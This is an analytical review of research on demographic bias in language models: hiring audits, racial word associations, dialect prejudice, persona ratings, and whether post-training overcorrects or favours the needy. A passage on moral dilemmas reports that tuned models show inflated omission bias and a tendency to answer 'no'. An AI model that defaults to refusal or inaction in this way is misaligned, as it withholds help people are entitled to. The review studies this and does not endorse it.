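*Monocultural Biases* is the closest independent check. It tested ten pairs of newer models, each pair from a different developer. It covered 76 occupations, most of which require a bachelor's degree, and built its job advertisements and candidate profiles from real labour-market data. Names signalled race and sex, and graduation dates signalled age. The models chose between two applicants 20 times for each version of a profile, with the order of the applicants reversed half the time.

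On average, post-training made the models about 1.5 percentage points more likely to call back Black applicants and 1.1 points more likely to call back women. Both shifts are in the same direction as Wang and colleagues' result, but they come mostly from a few models. Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the shift on race was almost zero. Without Nemotron Nano 3, the shift on sex fell to 0.5 points but remained statistically significant.

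Qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks in the base models and 16.5% in the tuned ones. Race, sex and age together explained 1.5% and 1.6%. So the applicant's group mattered less relative to qualifications after tuning, even though the bias against older applicants grew. This supports the view that post-training mainly improved the models' use of qualifications. But these figures are averages, and they combine models that lost a bias against Black applicants with models that gained one against older people.

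The study finds the clearest effect of post-training in age bias. The largest change was in Granite 4, which had no age bias as a base model but became 10 points less likely to call back older applicants after tuning. Sharpening can't create a preference that the base model lacked, so at least this skew probably arose in post-training.

The two studies found different racial preferences in base models. Wang and colleagues' base models slightly favoured candidates whose résumés stated that they were Black, while the base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised applicants with Black-sounding names by about 7 points. This may be because the studies tested different models, but it could also be because one stated race and the other implied it through names. Web text that states someone's race often concerns discrimination or diversity, while text that only contains a name usually doesn't,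 so a base model could learn to favour a stated group and still penalise the names associated with it.

### Audits of tuned models

Audits over several years suggest that the direction of bias in tuned models has changed. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), An, Acquaye and colleagues asked models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of an application. In many settings, the models were more likely to accept white applicants than Hispanic ones. Men with white names had the highest acceptance rate overall and men with Hispanic names had the lowest, although the ranking varied with the prompt.

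In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 tuned models released over three years. They gave the models applications to real US job postings, one at a time, and asked for a yes or no. In each of 24,024 pairs, the two applications differed only in whether the name was distinctively white or Black. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while most of the later ones favoured women.

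Gao and colleagues suggest that later post-training moved the models from reproducing a bias in web text to favouring minorities, and then, in some cases, towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred white names, GPT-4o mini slightly favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4 mini had no significant preference on race or sex. But the study tested no base models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had itself gone through post-training, so its preference may differ from its base model's. Developers also changed their pretraining data between 2023 and 2026, which could have changed the bias too.

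The largest racial gap in that audit was in the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the models in Wang and colleagues' pairs. The two studies agree on the direction of the gap, although they used different signals of race. The model's preference was inconsistent, however. Gao and colleagues found that changing the name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The 3-point gap implies that around 60% of those changes favoured the Black applicant and 40% favoured the white one.

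Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps with realistic prompts. In the tuned Mistral Small 24B, details about a real company raised the preference for Black candidates from about 2 percentage points to 11. Wang and colleagues' short, standardised résumés may therefore understate how much race affects a tuned model's decisions in practice. However, Karvonen and Marks didn't test disability or any base models.

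Their models also responded to race when the résumé only implied it. The team removed other signs of race and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. This preference could reflect something else about the colleges. To test that, the team used a separate set of simple prompts to find the directions in the models' internal activations that distinguish race and sex, then moved every candidate to the midpoint along those directions. The gap shrank sharply. In all the tests of this method, the remaining bias was below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

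The tuned models' choices therefore depended on an internal representation of race, which the models could infer from a college name. Applying the same method to both models in a matched pair would show whether this representation also affects the base model's choices, or whether it is present in the base model but affects choices only after post-training.

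## Racial associations in Llama 3 and other models before and after tuning

The tuned models in the hiring experiments mostly favour Black candidates, but in other tests, tuned models show prejudices that post-training failed to remove or even strengthened. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that post-training made Llama 3 70B much less likely to agree that "black" goes with weapons and guilt, but much more likely to pair those words when asked to sort a list.

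### Sorting words and agreeing with statements

Sun and colleagues adapted tests that psychologists use to find stereotypes people won't admit to. They wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. In the implicit prompts, they listed two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and told the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how much it agreed that black is more related to one of the objects and white to the other. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or terms for innocence and guilt. They kept the two kinds of prompt alike in length, word order and content.

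Parity is 0% on the explicit statements, because a model without the stereotype should reject every one that ties black to the bad word. When the model has to assign the words, parity is 50%, since it should give "black" the bad word half the time.

| Llama 3 70B | Base | Tuned | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The explicit result may overstate how much the model's attitude changed. A base model that answered the agreement question at random would also score about 50%, and base models often handle such questions badly. The tuned model could score low because it tends to disagree with any statement that compares black and white.

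Sharpening could produce the implicit result, even though it looks like a deepened prejudice. The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% is about a fourfold increase in log-odds, from 0.58 to 2.36. Wang and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the weights on job qualifications by roughly the same amount. Sun and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, so temperature played no part, but the wording of each prompt can still add randomness. The base model already leaned the same way, so this association probably came from pretraining.

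Two variations make the implicit score harder to interpret. In one, the team told the model to consider black and white purely as colours, and the tuned model's score hardly changed, at 93.6%. In the other, they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, which made the prompt clearly about people. The tuned model then favoured Black people, giving the Black name the bad word only 38.5% of the time, significantly below half.

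The score of 91.4% may therefore reflect negative uses of "black" in English, as in "blackmail" and "black market", more than any view of Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for judging offence, since a person who sees "black: handgun" on the screen can't check which sense of "black" produced it, but the names are better evidence of how a model values people. They would show overcorrection if the base model gave Black names the bad word more than half the time.

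### Whether the tuned model stops reading the words as race

Sun and colleagues propose that post-training teaches a model to be cautious about race, but only when it represents the text as being about race. In an ambiguous list, the tuned model interprets "black" as a colour, so the caution does not apply and the association remains. They compare this to people who claim not to see race and so overlook their own bias.

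They tested the idea inside the smaller Llama 3 8B using activation patching. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. The team ran an implicit prompt and saved the activations for "black" and "white". They then substituted these for the activations of a neutral word in a second prompt, which asked whether that word refers to race or colour. Their score is the resulting rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race", so a positive score means the model represents the word more as a colour.

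| Words in the implicit prompt | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The tuned model behaves as the explanation predicts. It represents "black" in an ambiguous list almost the same way as when the prompt labels the word a colour, and very differently from how it represents a name.

The base model's scores are all close to zero, which Sun and colleagues interpret as awareness of both meanings. But it scores nearly the same for DeShawn as for words that the prompt called colours. It probably answers the race-or-colour question badly. If so, the test can't show that it is more aware of race than the tuned model.

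In a second method, the models described their own activations in words. On implicit prompts, the tuned model produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model. But it also produced 60% fewer on explicit prompts, where it is supposed to take race into account. Post-training may simply have made the model less likely to mention race.

The team then tried to make the tuned 8B model more aware of race by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". The implicit score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, removing a little over half of the bias beyond parity. The replacement worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

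Fine-tuning on 431 examples worked even better, lowering the score to 42.4%. However, the examples did more than explain that "black" can mean a race. One answer says that white and Black employees often experience workplace policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". A model trained on such sentences learns that Black people suffer discrimination, and that alone might stop it from pairing "black" with "guilty".

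Replacing the activations is a cleaner test, but the result has another possible explanation. If the bad associations belong mostly to the colour, shifting the word's meaning from colour to race would weaken them even in a model that hasn't learned caution. Running the same replacement on the base model would help distinguish the two explanations, because that model hasn't had the safety training that supposedly teaches caution.

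Sun and colleagues' explanation for why the 70B model's two scores moved apart is plausible, but they tested it mostly on the 8B model, whose scores didn't move apart in the same way. The tuned 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the explicit statements, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model, so it showed little of the caution that the explanation depends on.

### Perceived competence by occupation

*Aligned but Blind* concerns words that only sometimes refer to people. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* instead used prompts in which users state their group and occupation, and measured how much expertise the model attributed to them. To find a direction for expertise, the paper averaged a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". Each prompt contains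 a work question and a line about the user, and its expertise score is how far the model's activations lie along that direction after the model has processed both.

The direction affects decisions. The tuned Gemma 2 2B would hire 49.6% of applicants for an IT job. Pushing its activations towards expertise raised this to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%.

The groups' order is stable before and after tuning, which seems to support the view that the unequal valuation comes from pretraining. But the paper is inconsistent about how much the groups differ. It describes racial disparities within individual models, yet also says that differences by race and gender aren't significant. If the groups barely differ, their stable order is weak evidence about where large skews come from.

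Gemma 2 9B's scores for white users fell with tuning. The tuned version rated Black and Hispanic women as more expert than other groups and white men as considerably less expert. This is close to what we would expect from overcorrection, though it occurred in only one of the three models.

The same model's hiring decisions didn't follow its expertise scores. It would hire 78.4% of applicants with Black women's names, 78.4% with Black men's, 76.6% with white women's and 80.2% with white men's. With 111 résumés per group, each rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the test would miss gaps as small as those in most of the other hiring studies.

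Tuning also made the models write in simpler language for users who said they had a low income than for users who said they had a high one. If the simpler answers leave out useful detail, post-training has introduced a bias that hurts a disadvantaged group, though some users might welcome the plainer language.

### Judging as a member of a group

Companies and researchers sometimes use language models in place of human raters, and may tell the model to answer as a member of a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how well this works with 11 matched pairs of models from five families. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how intimate tweets were and how polite work emails were, with and without a line such as "you are White". The paper then compared each model's predicted ratings with those of real people from the group.

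The added line, which told a model to answer as a member of a particular group, moved base models' predictions closer to the ratings that every group actually gave. It moved tuned models' predictions closer to the ratings given by white people, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, but further from those given by women, Asian people, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black people.

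Base models spread their predictions widely over the five-point scale, which could distort this comparison because a wide spread overlaps with almost any set of ratings. The team therefore checked whether each model's single most likely rating matched the most common human one. By this measure, the average improvement in base models rose from 0.014 to 0.032, while tuned models still showed almost none.

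The harm was greatest for offensiveness. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's real ratings were from the overall human average and how far naming the group moved the models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Shift in base models | Shift in tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 |
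| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 |

The base models' success is partly luck. Without a profile, they rated comments as more offensive than people did. Naming almost any group lowered their ratings, so they came closer to the human ratings whether or not they had learned anything about the group.

Comparing two groups avoids this problem because a shift common to both cancels out. Black raters scored comments 0.070 higher than white raters. Subtracting the shifts in the table gives a difference of 0.075 for the base models, which is close to the real one, and 0.106 for the tuned models, which is about 50% too large. Women and men gave almost identical ratings, but the models predicted that women would rate comments as more offensive, by 0.018 before tuning and 0.043 after.

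Tuned models exaggerate how readily Black people and women take offence. Safety training could cause this, since many of its examples presumably concern insults to these groups. Sharpening could also contribute, because tuned models make much more concentrated predictions, which could enlarge differences that already exist in the same direction in the base models. Whatever the cause, the stereotype is not hostile. A tuned model that filters comments for Black readers would probably remove more than they want removed, which fits overcorrection better than prejudice that survived tuning.

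Some errors begin in pretraining. Asian raters found emails slightly less polite than average, but naming this group made both base and tuned models rate the emails as more polite, by 0.047 and 0.029 respectively. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested an interview format in which the model states its own group. Base models still moved closer to all 16 groups, while tuned models moved further from all of them.

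### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known evidence that tuning hides racism without removing it comes from a study of dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English and had them describe the writers. The prompts never mentioned race. In one pair, the African American English version begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and the standard American English version begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

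The models' stereotypes about people who write in African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists have recorded among Americans, including those from 1933. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, three early models, associated the dialect most strongly with words including "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". Models also matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for defendants who used it. Other dialects and misspelled text did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English doesn't explain it.

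When prompts named African Americans, the same models produced much more positive descriptions. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained on human feedback. Their leading stereotypes about African Americans were all positive, while those about speakers of the dialect were all negative.

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of this study, compares GPT-3, which was not trained with human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. Stereotypes about African Americans were weaker and more favourable in GPT-3.5, but those about African American English did not improve. The models are only loosely matched because they also differ in other ways. The preprint attributes the results to developers filtering openly racist text out of the pretraining data and using human feedback to discourage what remains,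 while doing nothing about prejudice that never mentions race.

RoBERTa and T5 had not been trained on human feedback, but they described African Americans more positively than Americans had in any recorded psychological study. A model can therefore learn to speak well of a named group from filtered web text, before any preference tuning. This supports the view that models inherit favour as well as prejudice from pretraining.

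Preference tuning may also make the dialect prejudice worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work finding that reward models often prefer standard English to African American English, and are about 4% less accurate on text in the dialect. A chat model trained against such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect in its own answers. It might also learn to rate speakers of the dialect lower, although a preference about how to write doesn't necessarily change how a model judges people.

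More recent models still have the prejudice, and naming the dialect doesn't reliably reduce it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4) rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. All three gave the standard English version higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. The gaps were largest for traits closely related to language, such as articulation and incoherence, and smallest for determination.

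Showing the models both tweets at once generally widened the gaps. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52%. Labelling the dialects reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models rated tweets one at a time, but increased it in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model when they rated them side by side.

Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding, but Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while the labels here name a way of writing, and the models rated the tweet, not its author. A model could describe African Americans favorably and still follow a schoolbook rule that their dialect is unsophisticated. Kondapally and colleagues tested no base models, so their study can't show whether post-training reduced or increased the prejudice.

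### Named and implied groups

Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest a way to reconcile this section's findings with the hiring studies. Tuned models may favour Black people when a prompt states their race and disfavour them when it only implies it. The résumés in Wang and colleagues' study stated race outright, and the tuned models preferred Black candidates.

Several results contradict this rule. Gao and colleagues signalled race only through names, and nine of their 14 tuned models favoured Black names. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges even when nothing else indicated race. Sun and colleagues' word test also implied race only through names, and Llama 3 70B favoured the Black names too. By contrast, Nguyen and Tan found that tuned Gemma 2B admitted fewer Black applicants than white ones.

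A better version of the rule is that tuned models favour a group when they recognise that a cue refers to it. Names like Jamal and colleges like Howard appear in a great deal of writing about discrimination, so a model could easily associate them with race and fairness. The word "black" has no such association when it appears in a list with "walkman". The best support for this version comes from Karvonen and Marks, who found that the preference for Black candidates shrank sharply when they neutralised the models' internal representation of race.

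Dialect is also hard for this version to explain. People can identify speakers of African American English as Black more often than chance, and a model that has learned so many stereotypes about the dialect presumably associates it with Black people too. If recognition were enough, the dialect should lead to the same favourable treatment as a name.

A model may learn one attitude to a group and another to how some of its members write. The résumés in these experiments are in standard English whatever the applicant's race, so only the first attitude affects the choice. A Black applicant whose cover letter contained features of African American English might benefit from the first attitude but be penalized by the second. It is impossible to say which would have the larger effect, because no study here measures both on the same decision, and percentages of word pairs, ratings of tweets and log-odds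 of getting a job can't be compared directly.

Post-training didn't create the dialect prejudice or the association of "black" with bad words. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 already had the prejudice without human feedback, and the base Llama 3 already tended to make the association. It is less certain where the favour for named groups came from. RoBERTa and T5 described African Americans warmly without preference tuning, and the base models Wang and colleagues tested slightly preferred Black candidates, but GPT-3.5's descriptions were warmer than GPT-3's.

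## Whether tuned models favour disadvantaged groups or simply prefer the kinder answer

Post-training could make a model favour disadvantaged groups without teaching it anything about those groups. Raters tend to prefer considerate answers, so a tuned model may learn to give whichever answer seems kindest. When it can help only one of two people, it is usually kinder to help the one who needs it more. A model that has learned from web text that Nigerians are poorer than Americans and that Black applicants struggle to find work would then favour Nigerians and Black applicants.

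If the benevolence explanation is right, models learn to prefer the kinder answer in post-training, but they learn to associate certain groups with need in pretraining. If the models are overcorrecting instead, post-training changes how they value the groups themselves.

### Where the two explanations disagree

The two explanations make the same prediction whenever the protected group is also the needier one, as in most of the experiments so far. The prompts about saving lives, for example, gave GPT-4o only a patient's country, which also indicates how poor the patient probably is. Other choices separate the explanations better:

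| Choice | Benevolence predicts | Overcorrection predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Different groups, equal stated need | The skew shrinks | The skew remains |
| Same group, different need | The model favours the needier person | Nothing in particular |
| A poor majority member and a rich minority member | The model leans towards the poor person | The model leans towards the minority member |

A model that prefers needier people within a group could still be overcorrecting, because it could also have a separate preference for the group itself. Telling the model that people from different groups are equally needy is a better test, but some skew could remain even if benevolence is the only cause. For example, a model might infer that a Black applicant has fewer relatives to borrow from than a white applicant with the same savings.

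### Kinder answers to survey questions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether tuned models give kinder answers than people do. They took 406 questions from three large opinion surveys and a study of risky choices. They gave each model the profiles of real respondents, had it answer as those people, and compared its answers with the respondents' own.

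For each question, the team ordered the N options from least to most benevolent and gave option i a weight of i/N. Their main measure is

bias = Σ (i/N)Fᵢ − Σ (i/N)Gᵢ

where Fᵢ is the share of the model's answers that fall on option i and Gᵢ is the share of people's answers. Zero means that the model is as benevolent as people are. With four options, moving 10% of the answers from the least benevolent option to the most benevolent one raises the score by 0.1 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.075.

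The questions cover six dimensions. The paper's text mentions 18 models, but its results list 23, so the averages below include all 23. The paper doesn't give these averages.

| Dimension | Average bias | Models above the human level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm aversion | 0.068 | 22 of 23 |
| Social desirability (presenting oneself well) | 0.062 | 23 of 23 |
| Fairness optimism | 0.012 | 17 of 23 |
| Prosociality (motivation to help others) | 0.011 | 17 of 23 |
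| Benevolent interpretation | 0.005 | 14 of 23 |
| Emotional softening | 0.004 | 10 of 23 |

None of the six dimensions concerns demographic groups, so the study can't show that benevolence makes a model favour women or Black people. It can only show whether tuned models have the general preference that the explanation depends on. The evidence for that preference is also limited, because the models' prosociality, the dimension closest to helping the needy, barely differs from the human level. The models mostly avoid harm and give respectable answers.

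Li and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes to find where the bias comes from. Tuning raised the average bias at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with the largest increase at 32 billion, and slightly lowered it at 3 billion. They conclude that the bias enters mainly in post-training.

Random answers from the base models could produce part of that increase. Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people choose the four options, from least to most benevolent. A model that picks at random would then score −0.125, which is further from zero than any average in the table. If tuning only made the model's answers depend on the question, its score would rise towards zero. Li and colleagues found that changing the temperature shifted the bias by no more than 0.01, but they tested this on tuned models, and a base model's answers can be erratic for other reasons.

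The bias in tuned models is fairly robust. Translating the questions into Chinese changed its size in some of the three models tested but never its direction. It was largest when a model answered as itself, smaller when it played a respondent, and smallest when it predicted what that respondent would choose. In all three models with a switchable reasoning mode, reasoning before answering reduced the bias but did not remove it. Exchange rates between lives also move towards 1 when models reason, which would fit a common cause.

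Li and colleagues then rewrote the profiles to make the respondents selfish and tolerant of harm. This lowered the models' scores for fairness optimism, emotional softening and benevolent interpretation, but the models never scored below the human level on social desirability, prosociality or harm aversion. Post-training may therefore narrow the range of people a model can imitate. If so, a tuned model might favour the needier person even when prompted to decide as a hard-nosed employer would.

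However, benevolence may not be a single trait. Li and colleagues' measure rose with model size in the Qwen3 family. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), by contrast, found that small models endorse impartial concern for everyone's welfare most strongly, although most models endorse it more strongly than people do.

### Altruism and inaction in moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the tuned Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, and on these the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. On those, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they usually endorsed doing nothing.

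The models' preference for the altruistic option interacts with their preference for leaving things as they are. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. They were therefore more altruistic than people only when altruism required no change. If the two preferences add up in log-odds, they must be about equally strong, since they cancel out when the altruistic option requires action.

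Omission bias can't explain a choice between two job candidates, because hiring either one is an action. It could matter more for a yes-or-no decision about one person. So could the models' tendency to answer "no" however the question is worded, which Cheung and colleagues also found. On everyday dilemmas from Reddit, reversing the question shifted people's judgements by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. Because a general tendency to answer "no" applies to every group, it could change the size of a gap between groups but wouldn't create one.

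Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of these biases. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the chat version had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. The Centaur result shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause these biases, and that the content of the training matters.

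The comparison is often relevant to claims about kindness, but it traced only the omission and yes–no biases, not the altruism. Training for helpfulness is a plausible source of the altruism, but a base model could also have learned it from web text. Even for biases that differ between base and chat versions, fine-tuning may not be the main source. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) argue in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that a model's cognitive biases come more from pretraining than from fine-tuning.

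### Studies that vary need and group

AlDahoul, Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, came close to separating need from group membership. They had five tuned models act as a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers, one from the Global North and one from the Global South, a loose term for mostly poorer countries. The team forced this choice because the models always agreed to share when they saw only one request.

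The team used a classification that counts Qatar, Singapore and several other rich countries as part of the Global South, so they could estimate what each model would do if both researchers' countries had the same income per person.

| Model | Picks the Global South researcher | Same, at equal national income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
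| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 11% | 11–13% |

When the two countries had equal incomes, the three large models' preference for the Global South nearly disappeared or reversed, as the benevolence explanation predicts. Making the southern country ten times richer cut its researcher's odds of selection by a factor of nine or ten. The two small models preferred the Global North whatever the countries' incomes, which neither the benevolence nor the overcorrection explanation predicts.

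The equal-income figures depend on a fitted curve, because the southern country was richer in only 6.3% of pairs. In those pairs, the large models chose the southern country's researcher 38–44% of the time. The prompts never stated anyone's income, so the models had to infer it from the country. If safety material contains more defences of Ethiopians than of Qataris, overcorrection could produce the same relationship with income. AlDahoul and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't show whether the response to poverty came from post-training.

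A second experiment varied academic status among four researchers from the same country. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, and models tended to justify such choices with words like "need" and "limited". But GPT-4o never chose the undergraduate, and Claude preferred the tenured professor when the request was for a CV, so need was evidently only one consideration. The models also wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not explain the choices.

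*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) used names to signal race and sex in requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. Fourteen tuned models rated the requests, ranked them, or divided $10,000 among them. When requests differed only in the name, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. This again fits a preference for the kinder answer, since the stated need was identical.

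But the models may have recognised a test for bias. When Lukk also varied the applicants' circumstances, making the comparison less obvious, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. That figure doesn't show which groups benefited, so it isn't evidence that the models favoured minorities. When models rated one request at a time, they favoured minorities slightly, giving Black applicants 0.09 points more than white ones on a five-point scale. When they ranked requests side by side, they put Asian applicants slightly behind white ones.

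The reason for the need mattered far more than the name. People who had lost out through no fault of their own received $469 more than people whose choices had caused their trouble. Those people received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Someone who can't pay the rent because of drinking needs the money just as much, so the models weren't going by need alone. They followed the judgements of blame that surveys find among people, which they could have learned in pretraining.

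Models don't always put need first when equal shares are possible. In the medical dilemmas of *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models most often preferred justice to other ethical principles, and they more often interpreted justice as distributing resources equally than as giving more to those in need. A forced choice between two people rules out equal shares, so it may overstate how important need is to a model.

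### Results that benevolence doesn't explain

The tuned models in Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment penalised disabled candidates, which a purely benevolent model should not do. Post-training may have taught the models some benevolence, but not enough to cancel a prejudice inherited from pretraining. This would fit the finding that the penalty shrank relative to the weight on qualifications. One could also argue that harm aversion leads a model to spare disabled people a demanding job, but this is a weaker defence of the kindness explanation. If kindness can mean either hiring or rejecting a disabled person, the explanation predicts very little.

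Differences in need also can't explain the gap between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" in Claude Haiku 4.5's exchange rates. They don't easily explain why GPT-5 valued East Asian people about as highly as Black people either, since many East Asians live in rich countries.

Llama 3.1 8B preferred researchers from the Global North, but in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit it had the largest preference for Black names of any model. If a general tendency to favour disadvantaged people had caused its preference for Black names, it should have favoured researchers from poor countries as well. The tasks differ, and the model was very sensitive to the order of the options, but its preference for Black names probably has a more specific cause.

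### Testing need and group in a matched pair

Neither AlDahoul and colleagues nor Lukk compared a base model with its tuned version. A study that did so could have both versions choose between applicants for a job or a hardship grant, and vary group, stated need and qualifications independently. Need could be the number of months an applicant's savings would last. The researcher would fit

log-odds of choosing i over j = gΔgroup + nΔneed + qΔqualifications

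and compare the ratios g/q and n/q in the two versions. The researcher would also need a second set of applications with no information about need.

Suppose the tuned model treats membership of a disadvantaged group as worth one year of education when need is unstated. If stating need reduces that value to nearly zero, and n/q is much higher in the tuned model than in the base model, the likely cause is benevolence learned in post-training. If membership is still worth about a year when need is stated, overcorrection is more likely, provided the base model has no such preference. If the value of membership in years of education and n/q are both the same before and after tuning, the model inherited both preferences from pretraining.

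The applications should also differ in other ways, because models may treat everyone equally when only the group changes. It would help to include a poor group that safety material rarely defends, such as white people from declining mining towns. A benevolent model should favour them over better-off white applicants, and by as much as it favours equally poor members of a minority.

The researcher could then copy activations from the pretrained model into a few layers of its fine-tuned version. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs* (2025) found that this removed a bias in moral judgement. If it removed the tuned model's preference for needier people but left its preference for the disadvantaged group, the preference for the group could not depend entirely on the preference for needier people.

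## Same preference data on different base models

Post-training can pass on values from pretraining, so a tuned model's unequal treatment of two groups may come from pretraining even when its base model treats them alike. In RLHF, the chat model learns from a reward model, which developers usually make by training an existing language model further. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep some of the values of the language models they are built on, even when they train on identical preference data.

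To make a reward model, a developer has a language model output a single score, r, for each answer. The usual training method assumes that

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

and adjusts the model until its scores fit the recorded judgements. Those judgements cover only a tiny share of possible answers. For the rest, the reward model has to generalise, and it may rely on associations from pretraining when it does.

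### Freedom and love

Christian and colleagues examined ten open reward models that had done well on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the greatest thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst.

The words came from lists that psychologists use to measure two broad dimensions of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't scoring certain words highly regardless of context.

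The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The preference for agency is also only relative. The ten best answers of a Llama-based model still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model.

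A second set of lists covered moral concepts. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The word scores alone can't show whether a reward model that ranks "care" words highly also gives higher scores to kind decisions. If it does, a chat model's benevolence could depend partly on which base model its developer used for the reward model.

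Most of the ten models differ in their preference data as well as their base model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by mostly the same team, includes a comparison of two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom".

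Across all ten models, the base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly two models ranked words. But when the earlier study considered several influences together, leaderboard position mattered far more than the base model. The two are hard to separate because three of the four Gemma-based models were near the top of the leaderboard.

### Tracing the difference to token probabilities

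If reward models inherit these values, the language models they are built on should have them too. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and compared the probabilities each assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. Llama again ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. Both the base and tuned versions showed this difference, so it existed before either company's post-training. This is the study's best evidence that the values come from pretraining.

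The team also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, RLHF produces a tuned model in which

P_tuned(answer) ∝ P_base(answer) × exp(β × r(answer))

where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. Rearranging gives the reward that would turn one model into the other:

r(answer) = (1/β) × log[P_tuned(answer) / P_base(answer)] + constant

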